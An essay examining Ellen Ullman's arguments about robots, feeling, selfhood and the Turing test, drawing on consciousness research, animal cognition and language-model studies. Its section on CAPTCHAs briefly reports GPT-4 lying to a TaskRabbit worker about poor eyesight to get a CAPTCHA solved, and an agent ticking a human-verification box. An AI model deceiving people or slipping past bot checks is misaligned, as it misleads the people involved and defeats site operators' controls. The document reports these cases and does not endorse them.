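Nothing robots have done so far refutes him. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Some evidence points the other way. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do and robots could not. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots with simple grippers and cameras doing several of them, including turning a key and washing a greasy pan. But it had trained its system further on each task, and Brooks objects that the skill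 shown in such demonstrations does not carry over to other tasks.

Even if Brooks is right, his argument does little to support Ullman's. He argues that a hand with far better sensors is needed, but such a hand would not have to eat or be able to die.

### Whether Kismet could suffer

Ullman's claim about feeling is harder to test. She points out that an infant that gets no care will die, whereas Kismet had no body at risk, and she asks whether a creature whose flesh cannot hurt can feel fear or suffer. This is a fair criticism of Kismet. The robot's "drives" were numbers, and it would have come to no harm if its social drive had stayed out of range all weekend. But it is not obvious that giving a robot something to lose would make it able to feel. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger before its battery runs out, and hardly anyone thinks it feels fear. Ullman does not say what kind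 of risk feeling requires.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether there is something it is like to be that system. He avoids the word "sentience" because people use it in too many ways.

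Seth starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct itself. Some predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to control it. The brain predicts the condition the body ought to be in and then acts to bring it about, which keeps the animal alive. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while vision presents us with objects in space. Every cell also works to stay alive by continually rebuilding its own material and boundary. Neither a car factory nor a computer makes itself in this way. He argues that what living things do can't be cleanly separated from what they are, so there may be no program to extract and run on something else.

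In a well-known reply, functionalists imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person behaves as before and still says that coffee smells good. If consciousness needs living cells, it must fade or vanish during the replacement while the person's behaviour stays the same. It seems easier to accept that silicon can support consciousness.

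Seth, following the philosopher Ned Block, answers that this argument assumes its conclusion. If living cells matter, the person's experience would change, whether or not the person noticed. He also doubts that anyone could make the parts. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, which passes through cell membranes, and some of their firing seems to protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

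These details are good evidence that an exact silicon neuron would be very hard to build, but weaker evidence that consciousness depends on the features that are hard to copy. A burst of firing may both protect the cell and carry a signal, and perhaps only the signal matters to experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary sympathetic to Seth's project, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth claims only that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines, and that it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

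Other researchers try to assess AI systems without first settling this dispute. They derive indicators of consciousness from several theories and check whether a system has them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines such evidence into probabilities and concludes that the evidence against consciousness in language models is "not decisive". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces the experts' disagreement to the level of description they think consciousness depends on. A language model might qualify if a system's general organisation is enough, but no program on an ordinary chip will if the relevant processes include metabolism. The same paper predicts that more capable systems will meet more of the indicators, since some of these overlap with what general intelligence requires. Ullman could fairly answer that meeting more of them mostly reflects greater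 intelligence.

The companies disagree too. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues in the same report that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Ullman's claim about feeling is still a serious position, unlike her claim about intelligence.

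### Different matter, and the desire to live

Ullman writes that anyone who thinks sentience could arise in machines must believe that mind and matter are separable, like soul and body. This is one of two weak points in her argument that a mind needs a living body. Her claim does not follow, because functionalists think a mind always needs some matter and only deny that it has to be the kind we are made of. Similarly, a clock can use a pendulum or a quartz crystal, but it always needs some physical mechanism to keep time.

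Ullman may have been misled by Kurzweil, who hoped to scan a particular person's mind and copy it into a computer. She replies that sentience cannot be "taken off and placed elsewhere". Even if a mind cannot be moved, somebody might still build a new one from other materials.

Talbott found the other weak point soon after the essay appeared. Ullman explains sentience by the body's desire to live, but desire is already a form of sentience, so she has assumed what she was trying to explain. He says the same of intelligence and "striving". This is correct as a criticism of her wording. She could repair the argument by starting from something that involves no desire, such as the way a bacterium maintains itself and moves toward food, which is roughly where Seth starts. But then she would have to explain how self-maintenance turns into feeling, and why nothing else could. Seth partly explains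 how self-maintenance could do this, but admits he has no proof that nothing else could.

Talbott also argued that appealing to the body does little to help Ullman's case, because modern science reduces the body itself to equations and algorithms, and "these bits come from those bits". This argument is less convincing, because equations that describe a stomach still can't digest food.

In *AI's desire*, written for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Mike Loukides approached the problem as a programmer. He could imagine software that did almost everything better than he did, and even connecting a Go program to a speaker so that it invited passers-by to play. But he could not imagine the program wanting a game, or a robot that cried out when damaged actually feeling pain. He thought this was because he had seen the inside of such things and knew that somebody had made them. He ended by asking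 whether this was a failure of his imagination or a limit on what people can build.

The difficulty of imagining a machine that wants something is probably better evidence about imagination than about machines. In 1714, Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that pushed one another. A visitor to an enlarged brain would also find only such parts, yet brains do want things. Loukides was right, though, that an invitation to play is no evidence of a wish to play, and language models now produce such invitations easily.

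### The robot at dinner

Ullman returned to the subject in *Dining with Robots* (2004), an essay for The American Scholar. She recalls a programming teacher who compared a program to a recipe, with ingredients, steps and decisions. She remembered the comparison many years later, when she was about to cook beef from a book co-written by Julia Child. The recipe, good for entertaining "important guests" in a hurry, called for meat with a nice brown outside and a rosy centre, a sauce like Stroganoff, and a good red Bordeaux. Ullman tried to imagine the recipe as a program, but each phrase needed another explanation, of Russian nobility, why milk curdles or everything about wine, so she gave up and cooked the beef.

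A current language model can explain who the Stroganoffs were and why sour cream curdles, adjust this recipe for twelve guests, and suggest a Bordeaux at a given price. It can usually judge from a photograph of the pan whether the meat has browned. It sometimes makes mistakes, and it cannot taste the sauce. As with Dreyfus's chairs, nobody had to program the associations, because people had already written most of them down in cookbooks, histories and wine reviews.

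The second half of the essay has lasted better. Ullman imagines a robot as a dinner guest. It would learn at once that caviar needs a bone spoon, because metal reacts with the roe, but its mouth would be only for show. She asks whether the robot could feel pleasure, whereas philosophers usually ask whether a creature can suffer. Breazeal had told her that robots would want what machines need, such as good repair and human attention, and would be happy in their own way, as dolphins are. Ullman takes this more seriously than she had in 2002. She tries to picture a robot that enjoys a steady voltage as people enjoy wine, and a mind that delights in being fast, standardised and free of error.

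Two days after a long and messy dinner party, Ullman was in a supermarket looking at six unblemished limes. Packaged meals stood in rows, and varieties of apple had disappeared. She decided that she was no longer worried about robots passing for people. She feared instead that "we are becoming them."

This fear does not depend on whether a machine can feel, so the objections to Ullman's earlier argument do not apply to it. It is close to Lanier's complaint about people who borrowed money so that a program would give them a better credit rating. Her evidence is thin because it comes from one shopping trip, and she partly explains what she saw by saying that people work long hours and want to eat quickly. She blames "the robots' pleasures", but the robots in the shop were barcode scanners, and it was growers, supermarkets and tired customers who wanted identical limes.

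## Tricks, consciousness and recognition of one's own kind

Ullman's last argument in *Programming the Post-Human* (2002) came out of her talk with Brooks at MIT. She told him she thought Kismet played on people's emotions, then asked, "Are we just a set of tricks?" Brooks immediately said he thought they both were. He saw a person as nothing but molecules obeying physics. His group disliked discussing consciousness and called it "the C-word".

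Ullman asked Brooks whether he knew what consciousness was. He said no, and asked her what it was good for. She replied that people are born helpless and survive only by making contact with others. An infant must learn to distinguish one person from another and to tell from a face whether someone is a friend or enemy, parent or stranger. She said we acquire our own identity by recognising other people's, and everything we call consciousness "unwinds from that". She called this "not mystical", because it was a matter of life and death. Brooks looked at her for a moment and said, "Huh. None of our robots can recognize their own kind."

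After several months Ullman decided that this was the "something else" she had felt the roboticists were missing since the Stanford panel. She argues that sentience belongs to mammals, because their limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion, lets them read one another's inner states. When two such creatures pick each other out from all others, each knows that the other knows it, and they "create each other's identities". She thinks no mere set of mechanisms could do this. If it could, she says, snakes, lizards, fish and even single-celled paramecia should be able to do it too, since their bodies are full of marvellous mechanisms.

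### Kinds, individuals and selves

Brooks spoke of recognising a kind, whereas Ullman was talking about recognising individuals. A male moth recognises its own kind when it follows a female's scent, which is a simple task. Picking out an individual is harder, but a phone that unlocks only for its owner's face does it, and nobody thinks the phone has a self.

Feeling also seems to come before this sort of recognition. Babies cry in pain from birth, but most do not recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about eighteen months old. Ullman herself says, in comparing Kismet with an infant, that the infant's inner state "precedes the child's interchange with an adult". Yet she also writes that "Sentience begins with social life". These statements are consistent only if "sentience" in the second means selfhood. Read that way, her theory is plausible and has a respectable history, since the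 American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in the early twentieth century that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves as others do. But it does not explain whether anything could feel, which is what she had asked about Kismet.

Ullman also appeals to the fact that sexual reproduction shuffles genes, which makes nearly every human being distinct. She mentions identical twins as the rare people "without their own faces", but does not notice that they are a counterexample. Each twin has a self, so a self cannot depend on having a unique face or unique genes.

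### Wasps and fish

Ullman's biology was already doubtful in 2002. Reptiles, birds and fish have counterparts of the main limbic structures found in mammals, and some birds, such as crows and parrots, lead complicated social lives. In the same year Elizabeth Tibbetts published an experiment on the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, whose yellow face markings vary from one wasp to the next. She painted over some wasps' markings and put paint on others without changing how they looked. Nestmates were more aggressive toward the wasps with altered markings, but calmed down as they got used to the new faces. In 2011 Michael Sheehan and Tibbetts showed that these wasps learn to tell pictures of wasp faces apart faster than pictures of caterpillars or simple patterns.

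The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, is harder still for Ullman to explain. Another experiment from 2002 found that these fish preferred to stay near a client they knew. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a brown mark on the throats of four wrasse that were used to a mirror, and three of them scraped their throats after looking at their reflections. Gordon Gallup, who had devised the mirror test for chimpanzees, was unconvinced, partly because the mark looked like a parasite, which cleaner fish notice anyway. Kohda's group reported in 2023 that wrasse with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but seldom attacked photographs of themselves or images of their own face on a stranger's body.

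Ullman could reply that a wasp does not know that the other wasp knows it, and these experiments don't prove otherwise. But she had described to Brooks the ability to tell friend from enemy in order to survive, and a wasp does a version of this with fewer than a million neurons. She had offered the supposed failure of fish as evidence that mechanism is not enough, so by her own reasoning their success counts against her. The inference was weak anyway, because fish might have failed only because their mechanisms differed from ours.

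### Talbott's objection

Talbott found the essay's conclusion "disappointingly weak". He agreed that there is someone unique inside a person, but he did not think Ullman had clearly separated her view from that of the researchers she criticised. He also thought she gave up at the end, where she compares sentience to a hurricane.

The most damaging objection to Ullman's argument is that it treats consciousness as a function, which an engineer can try to build into a machine. She had told Brooks that consciousness is useful for forming alliances and avoiding enemies. Brooks could have accepted her whole answer and added recognition to his list of things to work on.

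Scassellati did roughly that after moving from Cog to Yale, where he and Kevin Gold worked on a small humanoid robot called Nico. Nico learned how movements in its camera image usually followed its own motor commands. It then compared three explanations for anything it saw moving: it was part of Nico, another agent, or an inanimate object. Over time, Nico came to classify its reflection in a mirror as "self" and a person as "other". This shows that even a modest robot can tell itself from others.

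Talbott suggested that Ullman should have observed her thinking from within instead of treating consciousness as an object. That may be good advice for studying one's own mind, but it doesn't help with a robot or a cat, whose thinking she could not observe that way.

### Language models and their own text

A modern equivalent of Brooks's remark is the question of whether a language model can recognise text that it wrote. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng tested this by showing each model pairs of news summaries, one of which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own about 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. After extra training on a few hundred examples, two weaker models exceeded 90 percent. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it tended to prefer them when asked to judge quality.

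Later results were less impressive. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues asked ten models whether they had written a passage, and which model had. Only four ever named themselves, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models mostly guessed that a passage came from the GPT or Claude families, whichever model had written it.

So Brooks's concession no longer holds in general, but the ability is unreliable and depends heavily on the test. It may also be shallow. A model tends to assign high probability to its own writing, so familiarity might be enough for recognition, much as an ant accepts a nestmate because it smells of the nest.

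It is also unclear what would count as an individual here. A company runs many identical copies of a model at once, each talking with a different person, and "itself" could refer to one conversation or to all of them. Individuality, which Ullman stresses, is a real difference between people and these systems, though it does not settle whether the systems feel anything.

Machines have turned out to be better at reading people's states of mind than Ullman expected; she thought only mammals could do it. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and about 1,900 people standard psychological tests. The model did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and irony, but worse at noticing tactless remarks. Follow-up questions suggested that it understood these remarks but would not commit to an answer. Ullman would say that GPT-4 has no inner state of its own to compare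 with other people's, but if that is so, reading others does not require one.

### The Turing test as a trick

Ullman thought Brooks's talk of tricks came naturally to a computer scientist, because the field's best-known test of intelligence is a "Wizard of Oz game". In her description, a person exchanges text with something behind a curtain, and if the person cannot tell whether it is human or a machine, the machine counts as intelligent. In the original version, from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, the judge questions both a human and a machine and must decide which is which. This is a harder test for the machine.

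Ullman is right that the Turing test rewards deception. Turing noted that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect sums would give it away. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran the three-person version with nearly 300 participants, some of them students in San Diego and the rest recruited online. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, was chosen 56 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from an even split. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 was chosen only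 36 percent of the time and Llama 38 percent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, was chosen 23 percent of the time.

The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success without making it any more intelligent, which means that much of what the test measured was the disguise. This supports Ullman's description. A far more capable model would fail at once if it admitted to being a model. Passing still shows some ability, because the program had to follow whatever a stranger chose to talk about and answer in the right tone, and nobody could have written such a disguise by hand in 2002.

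In a related experiment, Jones, Bergen and two colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and judge which speakers were human. The models could not recognise their own kind, and did worse than chance overall. People who read the same transcripts, with no chance to ask questions, also did worse than chance. Both groups judged the best GPT-4 speaker to be human more often than they did the actual humans.

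Ullman's best example of a person fooled by a machine is in a note on Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. Moravec wrote that Kasparov had "reported signs of a mind in the machine". Ullman says that in one game some accident of the program's calculations made it play unlike a machine, and that Kasparov then kept looking for the mind behind those moves, failed to find it, and played badly. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives a more exact account from one of Deep Blue's designers, who said a bug had made the program choose a more or less random rook move. Kasparov's team took the move for a sign of very deep calculation.

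Ullman concludes that "the human had projected sentience onto the machine". This is a good explanation, but it weakens her theory of recognition. She says that we find presence in another creature when we see that it knows us. Kasparov, one of the best judges of chess in the world, had this kind of impression of a program that did not know he existed. If such impressions are unreliable with machines, she needs another reason to trust them with animals.

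### Proving that one is human

Ullman opens the essay with a practical version of the same problem. In January 2002 a group of computer scientists and others met to work on the CAPTCHA, an automated test for telling people from programs, in order to keep software robots out of chat rooms and email. Ullman compares this with Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence", in which nobody can prove whether the politician Stephen Byerley is a robot. A CAPTCHA reverses Turing's arrangement, because a machine judges whether the user is human.

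For some years the usual CAPTCHA was a line of distorted letters. In 2014 Google reported that its software could read the hardest of these with 99.8 percent accuracy. Andrew Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve about 14,000 CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right between 50 and 84 percent of the time, while published automated attacks took under a second and were nearly always right. By 2024 researchers in Zurich had software that could solve every one of Google's picture puzzles, which ask the user to pick out, for example, all the squares with traffic lights.

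In a safety test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA by messaging a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and asking them to solve it. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

Many websites now rely less on puzzles than on signs such as how a visitor moves the mouse and what the browser has done before, but these can fail too. In July 2025, users watched OpenAI's ChatGPT agent tick a box to confirm that it was human. Some companies and researchers therefore want people to carry a credential issued after an in-person check or an eye scan. Ullman asked, "How do we tell a human from a machine?" Very few short tasks remain that only people can do, so on the internet the answer increasingly depends on who will vouch for the visitor.

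### Sadie

When she got home from Boston, Ullman bought a cheap plastic robot cat as a joke. In "Is Sadie the Cat a Trick?" (2003) she recalls that it whimpered if left alone for a while, and she soon found herself getting up to stroke its head. Her real cat, Sadie, sniffed the toy, found no animal scent and walked away. About an hour later Sadie came over, scratched lightly at Ullman's hand, got the petting she wanted and purred. Ullman remembered what Brooks had said and was briefly afraid of the cat. She looked Sadie in the eyes and asked, "Are you just a trick?"

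Sadie had recognised that the toy was not her own kind, but she did it by smell, much as an ant would. Ullman's better evidence comes from her daily life with Sadie. Sadie came to the door when her bowl was already full. In the mornings she lay down beside a heater that was still off and waited for Ullman to start writing, although she could have stayed in a warm bed with Ullman's husband. Food and immediate warmth don't explain this behaviour, but a learned habit might, since the heater would soon be on. At other times Sadie tore at a rug as though it were prey and ignored Ullman's shouts, so she was not doing it as a trick to get attention.

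Turing considered this sort of doubt and pointed out that nobody can be certain of another person's mind either, and that people get by with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". With a cat, there is also physical evidence. Sadie had a nervous system much like a human one, inherited from the same ancestors, and when she limped with arthritis, her joints had the same sort of damage that causes pain in people. These similarities are a much better reason to think she felt pain than anything Ullman saw in her eyes. The plastic cat and a language model that describes its feelings lack these similarities, but that does not show that something built differently feels nothing.

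Ullman does not claim to have settled the matter. She says she can't let go of the feeling that there was love between them, and that she now uses the robot as a bookend.

### What Ullman said later

Ullman returned to these questions in 2017, when *Life in Code* came out, in an interview with Lopatto for The Verge titled *How Silicon Valley's past predicts its future*. She said her view of humanoid robots had not changed. She thought computer scientists had largely come to agree that intelligence needs a body, but still gave too little weight to the idea that knowledge and the self are social. Language models have since made the need for a body look much less settled. They are a mixed case for the social idea, because they learned from an enormous record of people talking to one another but did not take part in those conversations.

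Her main example in these interviews was driving. She described a Google car that followed the rule for a four-way stop and had a slow collision, where human drivers would have caught each other's eye. In an online discussion, *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (Ullman and Davidow, 2017), she said that people "read" other cars and can tell when one is about to cut in. She expected driverless cars eventually, but thought they would need fresh lane markings and live information from cities about roadworks. She told Kirkus Reviews that she had bought the oldest and simplest car she could find. By 2025 the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities that had not rebuilt their roads for them. Waymo's software constantly predicts what nearby drivers and pedestrians will do, so Ullman was right that a car has to read other road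 users, but wrong to doubt that engineers would try to build one that could.

Ullman told Meis that code could not contain "the wildness of natural language", in which people break the rules of grammar and still make themselves understood. This was true of the code she had written, but language models easily handle misspellings, dialect and slang. GPT-4.5 even used slang to help it pass as human in the Turing test.

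She was more accurate when she warned, in Lopatto's interview, that AI "just learns from the present" and so keeps choosing the sort of people a company already has. The following year Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down those that contained the word "women's".

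Ullman's greatest worry was that people were losing control of software that nobody fully understands. In an earlier part of the online discussion *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (Lebkowsky and Ullman, 2017), she said that with machine learning, even the original programmers see the results but not how the code produced them. She said much the same in The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018), apparently her latest widely published remarks on AI, four years before ChatGPT. But she had told Meis that technology has no agency, because people create it, and that people can resist the damage it does.

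Ullman hoped that the public would learn some programming, to see that people write the code around them and can change it. But she also told Knowledge at Wharton that automation was starting to affect programmers themselves, through tools that wrote simple web pages. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so learning to program now gives an outsider less say in the code than she had hoped.
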